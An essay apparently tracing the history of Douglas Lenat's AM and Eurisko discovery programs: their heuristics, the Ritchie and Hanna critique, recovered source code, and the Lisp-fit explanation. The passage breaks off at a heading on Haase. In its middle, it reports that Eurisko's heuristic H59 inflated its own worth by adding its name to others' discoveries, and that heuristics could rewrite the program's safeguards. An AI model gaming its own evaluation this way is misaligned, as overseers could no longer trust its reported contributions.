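# Why AM and Eurisko Appeared to Work: The Reappraisals, the Recovered Code and the Turn to Cyc

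## What AM and Eurisko did and what was claimed for them

AM and Eurisko are programs that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s to find out whether a machine could make discoveries without being set a problem. AM, the subject of his doctoral thesis at Stanford University, started from elementary ideas about sets and reached numbers, prime numbers and some famous statements about them. Eurisko applied the method to other fields, including chip design and a war game, and was also meant to discover new rules for making discoveries. Both programs seemed for a while to find things Lenat had not put in, and both then stopped finding anything new of interest. The reasons have been in dispute since 1984, when Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of the AM work, and Lenat changed his own explanation more than once.

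Lenat wrote AM and Eurisko in Interlisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Both depend on being able to take other programs apart and change them, which Lisp allows because a Lisp program is itself a list.

### How AM works

Unlike most search programs, AM has no goal such as a theorem to prove or a game to win. Lenat's thesis, *AM* (1976), treats mathematical research as a search through an immense space of possible ideas, nearly all of them trivial, in which the researcher relies on rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose the next step. A heuristic has the form "if this holds, then try that", and it points towards promising steps without guaranteeing success. The thesis lists 242 heuristics, which Lenat rounds to 250 in his summary.

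AM stores each idea as a concept, a record with about 25 named slots, or facets, for such things as the idea's definition, examples, generalisations and worth (a number from 0 to 1,000). Lenat started AM with 115 concepts: sets, lists and "bags" (collections that may hold the same item several times), operations on them such as union, and a few general notions such as equality and composition (doing one operation after another). Most facets started blank. He left out numbers and any notion of proof. He meant the starting concepts to be those of a four-year-old, though the heuristics were those of an adult mathematician.

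The program's whole activity is to fill in and check facets. A couple of hundred concepts with ten or twenty blank facets each give it some 4,000 possible tasks, and one task takes ten to twenty seconds of computing, so it can never get to most of them. It therefore keeps an agenda, a ranked list of those tasks for which some heuristic has supplied a reason, and repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes the top task, for instance "fill in examples of primes".
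2. It collects the heuristics that Lenat attached to that concept and to its generalisations. For primes these include the heuristics for numbers and for concepts of any kind.
3. It runs the heuristics whose "if" part holds. A heuristic can write an entry into a facet, create a new concept, or put a new task on the agenda together with reasons for doing it.
4. When the task's allowance of time or memory is gone, it drops the task and takes the next.

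A formula sets the ranking. Each reason carries a rating *R*, and the act, the facet and the concept in the task have worths *A*, *F* and *C*:

priority = (√(sum of *R*²) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

The first factor cannot exceed 1. For the task "check examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, the square root of the summed squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100 for checking, 700 for examples and 800 for primes, the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408. That priority also gives the task about 41 seconds of computing time. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc first guess, which he kept because it worked.

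AM has no separate generator of moves. Its heuristics both make the suggestions and rank them, so removing one narrows the search, and without any the program would do nothing. In a chess program, by contrast, the rules of the game generate the moves and heuristics cut them down, so removing a heuristic widens the search.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat's *Results* (1978), a later version of the thesis chapter on AM's runs, lists more than two hundred tasks from one good run. The first task, finding examples of composition, fails. The next, on set union, also fails, because the program has no sets yet. The third task produces sets, and about forty housekeeping tasks follow.

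Then the program looks for examples of equality by testing random pairs, and hardly ever finds one. In an example from the thesis, two of 244 pairs of lists pass. One heuristic is that if a test almost never succeeds, a slightly weaker test may be more interesting. The program weakens the test by making small changes (mutations) to the Lisp text of its definition, and one of the weaker versions holds between any two collections of the same length. The program then constructs a standard bag of identical marks for each length, so that every collection of three items corresponds to a bag of three marks. The user renamed these bags "Numbers".

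Arithmetic follows from restricting the old operations to the new objects. Combining a bag of two marks with a bag of three gives a bag of five, so the union of bags becomes addition. The program found multiplication in four ways, one of them repeated addition, and raised the worth it assigned to the concept when the results agreed.

Another heuristic is to consider the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication gives the ways of factoring a number, and from these the program gets the number's divisors. A further heuristic is to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result. In the run that Lenat prints as his main example, the program finds no numbers with zero divisors, 24 with two and 11 with three, while only the number 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with three divisors are all squares of numbers with two. Because of this link, the program raises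 the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user names them "primes".

The conjectures came from the same kind of tabulation. The number 12 factors as 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. The program found that every number it tried had a factoring into primes alone, and then that each had only one such factoring, which is the unique factorisation theorem. When it treated addition the same way and looked for pairs of primes, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. (The task list in *Results* omits the word "pair" at this step, which makes the statement trivial, since any even number is a sum of 2s.) The printed trace includes a prediction that the conjecture will be "cute but useless", though Lenat warns that most of the program's English consists of fixed phrases and that he touched up the wording.

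AM proved none of this. It based unique factorisation on 17 examples, and it could not go beyond examples. At least once, it wrongly concluded from a handful of cases that numbers whose product is a square must themselves be squares. A counterexample is 2 × 8 = 16, since neither 2 nor 8 is a square.

Most of what AM produced was not valuable. Of about 200 new concepts, Lenat judged some 130 to be defensible and about two dozen significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". One of them tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third. Others came from repeatedly composing the operation of composition with itself. AM did spend, on average, only half as many tasks on the losers as on the winners. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a later version of another thesis chapter, reports that the losers' worth ended far below that of the winners in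 all but two cases.

Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan turned out to have studied in 1915. The other was a small application of Goldbach's conjecture to angles. Lenat writes that all the discoveries came from runs without guidance. This is true in that nobody steered AM towards them, but the user supplied names during the runs and, in the listed run, better procedures for square roots, factoring and divisors.

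### The first explanation: the heuristics

Lenat concluded in 1976 that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide a program through creative research, and that AM was as good as the heuristics it had. On this view, the heuristics were AM's source of power, meaning the part that accounted for its success and could not be replaced without loss.

When Lenat made AM alternate between its top task and one picked at random, it slowed down only by a factor of two, although its behaviour no longer looked sensible to an observer. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, performance suffered but did not collapse, so AM's success did not depend on finely tuned numbers. He also added concepts from plane geometry, such as point, line, angle and triangle, without adding any heuristics, and AM reached the congruence and similarity of triangles. This is probably the best evidence in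 the thesis that the heuristics were general and not a disguised recipe for arithmetic, but it is one experiment, and Lenat chose the new concepts himself.

Removing the single concept of equality kept AM from ever reaching numbers, so the starting concepts mattered as well as the heuristics. Lenat could not easily measure what any one heuristic contributed, because many were interwoven in large blocks of code.

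The same explanation accounted for the stall. As AM moved away from sets, its new concepts had fewer and fewer heuristics of their own, and it had to handle numbers with heuristics meant for objects in general. It needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up but could not make them. This was partly because the "if" part of a heuristic could be almost any piece of Lisp, which made it hard for the program to inspect or build one. Lenat also saw a deeper difficulty in that heuristics are mostly "compiled hindsight", and a program entering a new field has no hindsight about it yet. Still, his intuition was that the right ten rules about rules might repair this weakness.

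### Eurisko: heuristics that work on heuristics

Eurisko was the attempt to act on that diagnosis. The reasoning was that if AM could develop concepts but lacked heuristics, then heuristics should become concepts too. In his 1983 report, *EURISKO*, Lenat recalls that adding heuristics as one more field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward in 1976, but it took him about six years to get results he regarded as successes.

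In Eurisko each heuristic is a record like any other, with slots (AM's "facets") for its conditions, actions, worth and past performance. A heuristic that applies to operations in general, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it", therefore applies to heuristics too, and the program needs no separate class of rules about rules. Eurisko also replaces AM's single agenda with several, one for each broad topic, so that it can stay with a topic even when it is finding little of interest there.

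Lenat describes one such episode. A heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic put the task of generalising it on an agenda. Eurisko generalised H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the preliminary test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed that test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

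Giving Eurisko's rules access to one another had odd consequences. H59, an early rule the program produced, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards written there, so Lenat eventually protected a small part of the program from changes by the rest.

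Eurisko worked in eight fields, mathematics among them. The result that drew the most attention came from a game.

### The Traveller fleets

Traveller is a science-fiction game, and *Trillion Credit Squadron* is a version of it in which each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fights the other fleets. The battles need little tactical skill, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the fleet's design. The design rules run to well over a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ships, which makes too many possible fleets to search exhaustively. Lenat entered a Eurisko fleet in the national tournaments in California in 1981 and Maryland in 1982, each with six knock-out rounds, and won both. Neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the 1981 tournament.

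Lenat prepared Eurisko by entering 146 concepts by hand to describe weapons, damage, ships and the rules of combat, and he supplied a reasonable first fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated a battle between the old and new versions, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It compared the two designs to derive design rules that would have favoured the winner, tested those rules against earlier battles, and used the ones that passed to guide the next changes. By the time of the report, this process had used 1,300 hours on a Xerox computer built to run Lisp.

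The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Most of its opponents brought about twenty big ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5 in the first exchange of fire, but after four exchanges Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet also included a tiny vessel so agile that no ordinary ship could hit it. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet and the enemy failed to destroy it round after round. In the final, the opponent resigned after Lenat explained that, if the battle went badly, he could leave this ship alone at the front, repair all the others behind it and start again.

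The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, among other things, banned repairs. This made many of Eurisko's specific design rules useless. A more general rule, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, still worked. Eurisko used it to quickly find a ship with practically no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of that fleet was fast and had no armour. This is some evidence that Eurisko had learned a heuristic that still worked after conditions changed, though only across two versions of one game.

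It is hard to say how much of this was Eurisko's doing. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught faulty rules that would have wasted a great deal of time. He reports no run without the regular removal of heuristics for comparison, and he is the main source for the whole story.

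Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's creators had not foreseen, rather than principles of naval design. Under the rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not mind, since the aim was to win a tournament. He even counted the program's lack of common sense as an advantage here, because human fleet designers borrowed ideas from real warfare, while Eurisko had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. He wrote that perhaps the program will have "arrived" when it first fails to win.

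## Ritchie and Hanna's critique, the missing code and its recovery

Nearly everything known about AM and Eurisko comes from Lenat, and for forty years hardly anyone could compare his descriptions with the programs. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, two computer scientists working in Britain, instead read his thesis closely and asked whether the program it describes was the one that produced the results.

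Ritchie and Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) uses AM to illustrate a general complaint about AI research. They argued that much of the field consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained, which gave other researchers no stable base to build on. They granted that AM's performance was impressive but found its techniques "somewhat obscure". The complaint applies especially to AM because Lenat had claimed that a few hundred general heuristics are enough for mathematical discovery. If they are, then the list of heuristics in the thesis is the theory, and it needs to match the program.

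Some of Lenat's colleagues had similar misgivings about his writing. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a message to Lenat from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Daniel Bobrow (1981) complained that a draft "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results" (ARPA was the defence agency that funded much American AI research). Bobrow wrote that the draft contained so much advertising that he could not tell exactly what the results were.

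### The charges and Lenat's replies

Lenat answered the critique twice. He drafted the first reply in October 1982, when the critique was still a manuscript, and the draft survives among his files in a Stanford archive. It is franker than most journal articles. Lenat writes that looking over AM's code again "sends shivers down my spine", that he strongly agrees with the critics' moral, and that he wishes they had picked somebody else's program. His published reply is part of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), written with John Seely Brown of Xerox and printed directly after the critique in *Artificial Intelligence*. The rest of that paper offers a new explanation of AM's success, based on the fit between Lisp and mathematics.

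The draft addresses the objections in order, starting with those about the control structure. Ritchie and Hanna asked how "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks, fitted into the simple cycle that the thesis describes. Lenat replied that AM kept them in one big list and ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly varying threshold. The rules' place in the program had changed from month to month. They were first parts of facets, then facets in their own right, and finally the separate list.

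The critics had also noticed that, by the thesis's own scheme, the rules for judging how interesting a concept is belong with the rules for filling in its worth. Lenat agreed, admitted that the program did not store them there, and said he wished he had thought of it. Some headings in the thesis's appendix of heuristics also misstated where the Lisp program stored the rules.

Lenat said the critics had guessed the right answer on all these points, so the thesis could not have been too sloppy. That is partly fair, but they could not know they had guessed right until he told them, and a reader who guessed differently would have built a different program.

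The conditions of the rules raised a harder problem. The "if" part of an AM heuristic is a series of tests. The first must name the facet and concept to which the rule applies, and AM uses it as a quick filter. The remaining tests can be almost anything, and the thesis's examples include "It's Tuesday" and whether the user has used the system before. Many of the actual rules depend on terms that the thesis leaves vague. Rule 218 applies if two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces a value with a "very similar" one. Rule 2 raises the priority of tasks about anything the user has recently mentioned, so the user can steer the program, perhaps without meaning to.

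Other conditions begin "After trying to ...", and Ritchie and Hanna asked how a rule could test for this. Lenat explained that AM ran the gathered rules in order, then ran them again, and kept a detailed trace of its work on the task. A rule could therefore check whether any other rule had already found an example. This mechanism is reasonable, but it depends on the second pass and the trace, neither of which is visible in a list of if-then rules. It is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's insistence, in the same draft, that the control structure was as reported and that only some of the rules were complicated.

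The explanation does not clarify the vague terms. Some Lisp code in AM determines what counts as "similar", and if that code is sophisticated, it is partly responsible for AM's discoveries.

On the number of rules, Lenat thought the critics had misunderstood the thesis's statement that some rules were blended together at the Lisp level. When three rules for producing examples worked together, he had often written them as one moderately large block of code, which the appendix might still present as three rules. The code had about 150 rules, some of them very big, while the thesis lists about 240. He added that researchers had since learned from AM and other work of the period, such as the medical expert system MYCIN, why rules should be separate in the code as well. The blending matters more to the thesis's argument than the count does, because it had kept Lenat from easily measuring what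 any one heuristic contributed.

The most damaging charge was that AM's discoveries might have come from procedures that the thesis mentions but does not explain. For example, all of AM's arithmetic depends on its weakening of the Lisp test for equality. If AM's author had set the program up to make that particular edit, he would have supplied the arithmetic himself.

In his answer in the draft, Lenat conceded a good deal. He wrote that the obscure passages were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". They dealt with automatic programming, the writing of programs by other programs, which was the original subject of his thesis under his supervisor Cordell Green. He called the synthesis and testing of tiny Lisp programs "a fundamental source of power in AM" and sent interested readers to two papers he had written in 1975. He also regretted using the word "hack" for some of this code. He had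 meant knowledge about how to write Interlisp code, not anything specific to mathematics or to the results AM was supposed to reach.

If that is right, AM did not follow a disguised recipe for arithmetic, which was the worst suspicion. But it also means the thesis emphasized the wrong part of AM, since readers would have credited the heuristics with work done by the code that wrote and tested programs. Lenat did not settle on the new emphasis immediately. One abstract of his paper with Brown still describes AM's source of power as "a large body of heuristics".

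Lenat and Brown sorted the difficulties that the critics had raised into four categories. The most common were miscommunications, and the most serious were omitted heuristics, which were rules that AM used but the thesis left out. The omissions are hard to dismiss as a problem of presentation, because Lenat's central claim was that the heuristics were sufficient, and an incomplete list cannot show that. The claim might still be true of the complete set, but checking that would require the code.

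As for the plea for better standards of reporting, Lenat wrote in the draft that he would not tackle it at all.

The critique had a long life as a text about method. A collection edited by Partridge and Wilks, *The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1990), reprinted it, and Ritchie (1994), in *Learning from AM*, came back to the subject in another book chapter. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, in a posting to an online discussion group, put a related point more sharply. He counted AM as a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, and as a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. This seems the fairer way to divide the blame. Lenat left gaps in his account, but experiments could have filled many of them, and the field as a whole did not run them. (Kenneth Haase's later reimplementation was a partial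 exception.)

Opinions differ on how large the gaps in the thesis are. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a programmer's guide to the literature, attributes some of the later criticism to misunderstandings caused by Lenat's informal way of writing out the program. One programmer who set out to rebuild AM for chess as a school project reported that the thesis contained all the necessary details and that the work was going well. He was adapting the method to a new field, though, which is easier than reproducing AM's own results.

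### Who could read the code

AM was never secret, so in principle someone could have checked the thesis against the program. In the thesis, Lenat says where to find the running program, on a Stanford computer called SUMEX, names the four files, and jokes, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" His *AM coding in Interlisp*, a computer printout from December 1975, went into Stanford's archives, and the papers of the Lisp historian Herbert Stoyan contain more AM material.

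In practice this was difficult. AM needed a PDP-10 computer and the January 1975 release of Interlisp, which took up more than half of the machine's main memory before AM had started. As the hardware disappeared, someone with a copy of the files could have read them but no longer run them. No copy of AM stayed in public circulation.

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, so outsiders had only the papers. People at Stanford did examine the project up close. Barbara Hayes-Roth (1983) assessed it in the three-page *Review of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*, now in the university's archives, with contributions from Edward Feigenbaum and Michael Genesereth. In *Obituary for Cyc*, a history of Lenat's later project based on archival research, Yuxi Liu (2025) relates the secrecy to the fact that Lenat was unimpressed by open source and disliked academia.

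People asked for copies of Eurisko on mailing lists in the 1990s. Jim Choate (1998), in *Anyone know where to get EURISKO?*, wanted to translate it into another programming language for work on number theory. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who became known for his writing on the dangers of advanced AI, reported in *Re: EURISKO?* that he had written to Lenat at his company, Cycorp, and received no answer. He was replying to someone who believed that a friend had once got a copy from Lenat and used it to develop a chat-room program. That account is hearsay, and no such copy ever surfaced. Lenat later told people who asked that he had not kept the programs.

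With the code missing, it was easy to believe almost anything about Eurisko. Yudkowsky once wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a programmer writing as cousin_it quoted this and found it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough from thirty years earlier. He asked whether Eurisko might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner, and proposed that the site's members write their own version.

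Yudkowsky replied, "I'm glad the source code isn't published". He saw Eurisko as a first step towards machines that improve themselves by trial and error, without anyone having a precise theory of what they will become. He did not think Eurisko itself had gone far enough down that path to be dangerous. Another commenter, asciilifeform, thought there was nothing to fear. He believed Eurisko was a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, because only Lenat had seen the code.

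Neither of them could point to anything in the program. The most useful contribution was probably cousin_it's own attempt to get started. cousin_it skimmed three of Lenat's long papers, which another member, Richard Kennaway, had made available, and still could not say what Eurisko's main loop looked like. This was not a close reading, but the main loop is the first thing a programmer would need to know. Ritchie and Hanna's complaint about AM evidently applied even more strongly to Eurisko, because no thesis described it.

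Several commenters defended Lenat by pointing out that he had undoubtedly won the Traveller tournaments. One thought it very unlikely that a newcomer could beat such dedicated players two years running without real help from a program, but conceded that Eurisko might have been mainly a simulator, with Lenat judging the designs. In that case, his advantage was that no other player had a simulator. The victories are consistent with either account, so they don't show how much the program discovered.

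### The files in the Stanford archive

Many of Lenat's files from the 1970s and early 1980s had survived on SAILDART, an online archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's computer files that Bruce Baumgart created and runs. Earlier searches had found nothing because a password protected Lenat's part of the archive during his lifetime. The archive opened that part after he died on 31 August 2023.

The discovery began on 24 November 2023, when a Lisp programmer known as White_Flame joked in an online chat about how odd it was that Lenat had invited people to copy AM and a few years later had become so protective of his software. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes what followed. "AM" is useless as a search term, but Lenat's thesis also gives the file names. A search for those led to SAILDART and to a set of directories containing AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller.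 The AM directory includes the 1982 draft reply to Ritchie and Hanna.

Another programmer, seveno4, soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame. This was possible because volunteers had already been restoring Medley, a later version of Interlisp, for modern computers. seveno4's repository contains the source and short instructions for running it. The user compiles one file, loads it, switches on the graphical display and starts the program with a number from 0 to 100, which sets how much it prints as it runs.

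So Eurisko existed, which rules out the suspicion that Lenat simply made it up. It may still have done much less than he said. Running the program does not settle that question, and no one claims in the repository to have reproduced the Traveller fleets or any other published result.

The version that runs appears to date from 1981, before the second tournament and the long papers of 1983. Lenat did his Traveller runs on a Xerox machine, whereas SAILDART preserves files from the Stanford laboratory's own computer. The published accounts of the find mention no copy from the Xerox machines, and the later versions may well be lost. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller players' forum, says that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

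The recovered AM files also date from different times. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White_Flame warns that CON6, one of the main files, is much newer than the others, and that TOP6, another main file, has since been split in two. The archive also holds older versions of CON6, which may be the ones that belong with the rest. This fits Lenat's 1982 remark that the Suggest rules moved around from month to month. Because AM was constantly revised, anyone who wants to check the thesis must first work out which versions of the files produced the runs it reports.

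That was not possible before 2023, but now it only requires patient work. Someone could list the heuristics that the thesis omits, read the code that decides when two expressions are similar, and test Lenat's claim that his "hacks" contained nothing specific to mathematics. A programmer who read both sources in 2024 found AM nearly unreadable despite its many comments, and Eurisko much clearer because its records have named slots. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of either program with Lenat's papers.

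The obvious experiment for Eurisko is to give it the Traveller concepts and the starting fleet and let it run without interference. Lenat never reported such a run, and the source code does not record which rules he removed or rewarded by hand. If an undisturbed run still produced strange, winning fleets, it would support his account of the program's share in the victory. A failure would be harder to interpret, since it might be due to the lack of human intervention or to the wrong version of the files.

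## Lenat and Brown's explanation: the fit between Lisp and mathematics

Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to the language its concepts were written in rather than to its heuristics. They presented this explanation at an AI conference in 1983 and at greater length in a journal article a year later. Lenat made the same argument, with samples of code, in his 1983 report on Eurisko.

AM defined each concept with a small Lisp program that tested whether a given object was an example of it. The test for "set of sets" checked that the object was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with the broader "list", which turned the definition into a test for lists of lists. AM assumed without checking that the edited test defined some concept, set up a record for it, and looked for examples later. Lenat concluded that AM had been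 exploring "small Lisp predicates", tests a couple of lines long, rather than mathematical concepts as such.

Editing of this kind works only if useful ideas have short definitions. If a language has ten building blocks, there are 1,000 ways to fill three places and a trillion ways to fill twelve. A program that edits definitions without understanding them will therefore often find a three-piece idea by chance, but almost never a twelve-piece one. The concepts of elementary mathematics happen to have short definitions in Lisp. Lenat credits this to John McCarthy, who designed the language, and to the logician Alonzo Church, whose notation for functions McCarthy borrowed.

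The same premise explains why AM stalled. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random edits to Lisp code that long rarely produce anything useful.

Heuristics were in that position from the start. Many had an "if" or "then" part longer than a page of code, because Lisp isn't especially suited to expressing heuristics concisely. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another, the results were terrible "time after time".

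AM depended on a fit between Lisp and mathematics that it had not created and could not maintain. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, its success looks "much more like a fluke". He discounted its discovery of arithmetic because AM began with the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to hold numbers being added or multiplied. He also admitted that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his criteria for a suitable field from the same runs he was using them to explain.

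### From equal lists to numbers

AM's route to numbers shows both how much a small edit can do and how much the reader adds to the result. Two lists are equal if their first items match and the remainders of the lists are equal as well. In simplified code:

```
equal(x, y):
    if x or y is empty:  true only if both are empty
    otherwise:           first(x) = first(y)  and  equal(rest(x), rest(y))
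```

Now delete the comparison of first items and rename the test:

```
same_length(x, y):
    if x or y is empty:  true only if both are empty
    otherwise:           same_length(rest(x), rest(y))
```

One deletion turned a test for identical lists into a test for lists of equal length. Given the lists (a b c) and (d e f), the original test returns "false" at once, because a is not d. The edited test removes one item at a time from each list until both are empty, then returns "true". Given (a b) and (d e f), the first list runs out before the second, so the edited test returns "false".

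Another possible deletion keeps the comparison of first items and drops the comparison of the rest. AM seems to have done something equivalent. A second weakened form of equality, which ignores everything in a structure except its first entry, appears in a log of a June 1976 run, in two files on SAILDART. AM stored a bag containing A and B as (BAG A B), with the type in front, so this version tests whether two things are the same kind of structure, which is also a meaningful idea, though a less fruitful one. Two small deletions from one definition gave two sensible concepts, which is the sort of success rate that Lenat and Brown's argument requires.

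The next step belongs to an operation called CANONIZE. It takes a strict test and a weaker one and looks for a way *C* of rewriting objects into a standard form, so that the weaker test on the originals always agrees with the strict test on the rewritten versions:

same_length(*x*, *y*) exactly when equal(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

According to the log, AM found *C* by experiment. Changing a structure's type did not affect the same-length test. Neither did reordering its elements, so the standard form could be a bag or a set, which have no order. Repeated elements did affect the test, so the standard form had to be a bag or a list, which allow repeats. Only bags satisfied both conditions. The test's result did not depend on what the elements were, so AM replaced each of them with the same symbol, T.

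The second file on SAILDART records the outcome. AM applied *C* to its examples and got 211 results, but only seven different bags, containing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 Ts. It called this class CANONICAL-BAG-STRUC. It also noted an analogy between operations on bags in general and the same operations restricted to the new class, which is where arithmetic comes from. Two tasks later, the user interrupted the program and renamed the class NUMBER, then renamed *C* SIZE.

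Lenat and Brown say that their findings raise questions about "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that AI programs discover. AM represented a number as a bag of Ts, with no information about using numbers to count sheep or measure a field. A reader who sees the word "number" in the output supplies that knowledge. Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt the programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the point more precisely in a 1987 paper, writing that AM had produced seven tokens, one for each size it had met, and that it was Lenat who connected each token with the whole class of collections of that size.

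The reader does not supply all the meaning, though. The union of two bags of Ts behaves like addition whatever anyone calls it, and the later conjectures about primes depend on facts like this, not on the name. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concedes that one could call this part of his complaint merely philosophical, because AM went on to behave just as it would have with a proper concept of number.

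By recognising the new class as numbers and renaming it, Lenat may also have steered AM towards them. In the log, none of the top three tasks just before the renaming concerned the class. The first task listed afterwards is to check the examples of NUMBER, and one of its two stated reasons is that the interestingness of NUMBER "has changed recently". The log does not include a cause for this change, but AM had a rule favouring whatever the user had just mentioned.

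### Breaking heuristics into small pieces

If heuristics failed because they were long pieces of Lisp, the remedy was a language that made them short. Lenat did not consider this until 1979. He looked for recurring code in the "if" and "then" parts and gave each recurring kind of test or action its own slot. For example, many rules printed a message at the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there from the "then" parts in shortened form. By 1983 Eurisko's heuristics no longer had a general "if" or "then". The average piece of Lisp in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations were again producing a high proportion of useful rules.

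Short pieces are easier to find, and each slot also indicates what kind of entry it holds. An entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts is always a series of commands that create new records, usually by copying an old one with changes. It should take about ten seconds per record. A program that uses this information can make edits that fit the format.

Eurisko's work on Lisp programming is a useful check on this account. Lenat described about 200 common Interlisp functions in Eurisko's format and let the program experiment with them and with parts of its own code. It succeeded only with functions that he had broken up into slots. Changes to ordinary, undivided programs nearly always produced errors. One failed edit dropped a condition joined by "and", the same kind of cut that turns equality into same length. In a mathematical definition, "and" usually joins conditions that can be checked in any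 order, but in a working program it often means "do this first, then that". If a program checks that a list has any items before taking the first item, removing the check makes the program crash on an empty list. Eurisko eventually arrived at a heuristic that distinguishes the two uses.

Both kinds of function were written in Lisp, so the language alone cannot explain the difference. The size of the pieces and the information the program has about their purpose seem to matter at least as much as Lisp's fit with mathematics. This is consistent with the remedy but makes Lisp somewhat less central to the explanation.

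A fixed set of slots would not work for long, because in a new field the existing slots fill up with long lists of entries. Eurisko therefore had rules for splitting them. Under one rule, it proposed dividing any type of slot that held three times as many entries as the average. When Eurisko was designing chips, the slot for a device's parts grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and the program replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. It created about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The 1983 paper, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), describes the search for a suitable representation as just as serious a part of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck (the difficulty of getting what people know into a program) as communication between people and machines.

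### Eurisko's results in mathematics

Mathematics allows the closest comparison with AM, because Lenat started Eurisko with the same set-theory concepts. He also gave it 50 heuristics, developed with Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, that covered most of what AM's much longer list had done. Eurisko duplicated many of AM's results. It spent about half its time on useful discoveries, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter trying to make new heuristics and slots.

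Starting with about 200 mathematical concepts, Eurisko ran for some 500 hours and evaluated another thousand. It rated 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new types of slot. One of the heuristics is that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute a function's inverse, even if you will use the inverse only once. Eurisko derived this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, but whose inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, is slow.

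This advice is sound, but it is about computing. Lenat reported "sadly" that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. AM had lacked such heuristics, and Eurisko was supposed to supply them. He suggested that so many great minds had worked on elementary mathematics that little remained to find by simple means, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first explanation is weaker than it looks, because a heuristic that mathematicians already knew would still have been new to Eurisko, and rediscovery had counted in AM's favour.

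Eurisko introduced three of the new slots because the functions it generated were so often trivial, in that they always gave the same answer, returned their input unchanged, or did exactly what the function they came from had done. Even in mathematics, then, many small edits yielded nothing useful, and the program needed help to recognise them.

The remedy failed completely for Eurisko's main loop, which selects a task, carries it out and reviews the result. The loop was itself a set of records with slots, so that the program could improve its own control code. This let Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when a function was taking suspiciously long and might be stuck, but its attempts to modify the loop "always resulted in bugs". Lenat blamed the program's poor knowledge of programming and of learning. Dividing code into slots evidently does not make every change to it safe, and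 one error in the control code can make the rest of the program fail.

The improvement elsewhere is also hard to attribute to the slots. Between AM and Eurisko, Lenat also rewrote the heuristics, changed the agenda and replaced some of the program's methods by hand, including an inefficient factoring procedure that the program had found. He reports no run in which only the slots differ.

### Haase: concepts that AM could not build on

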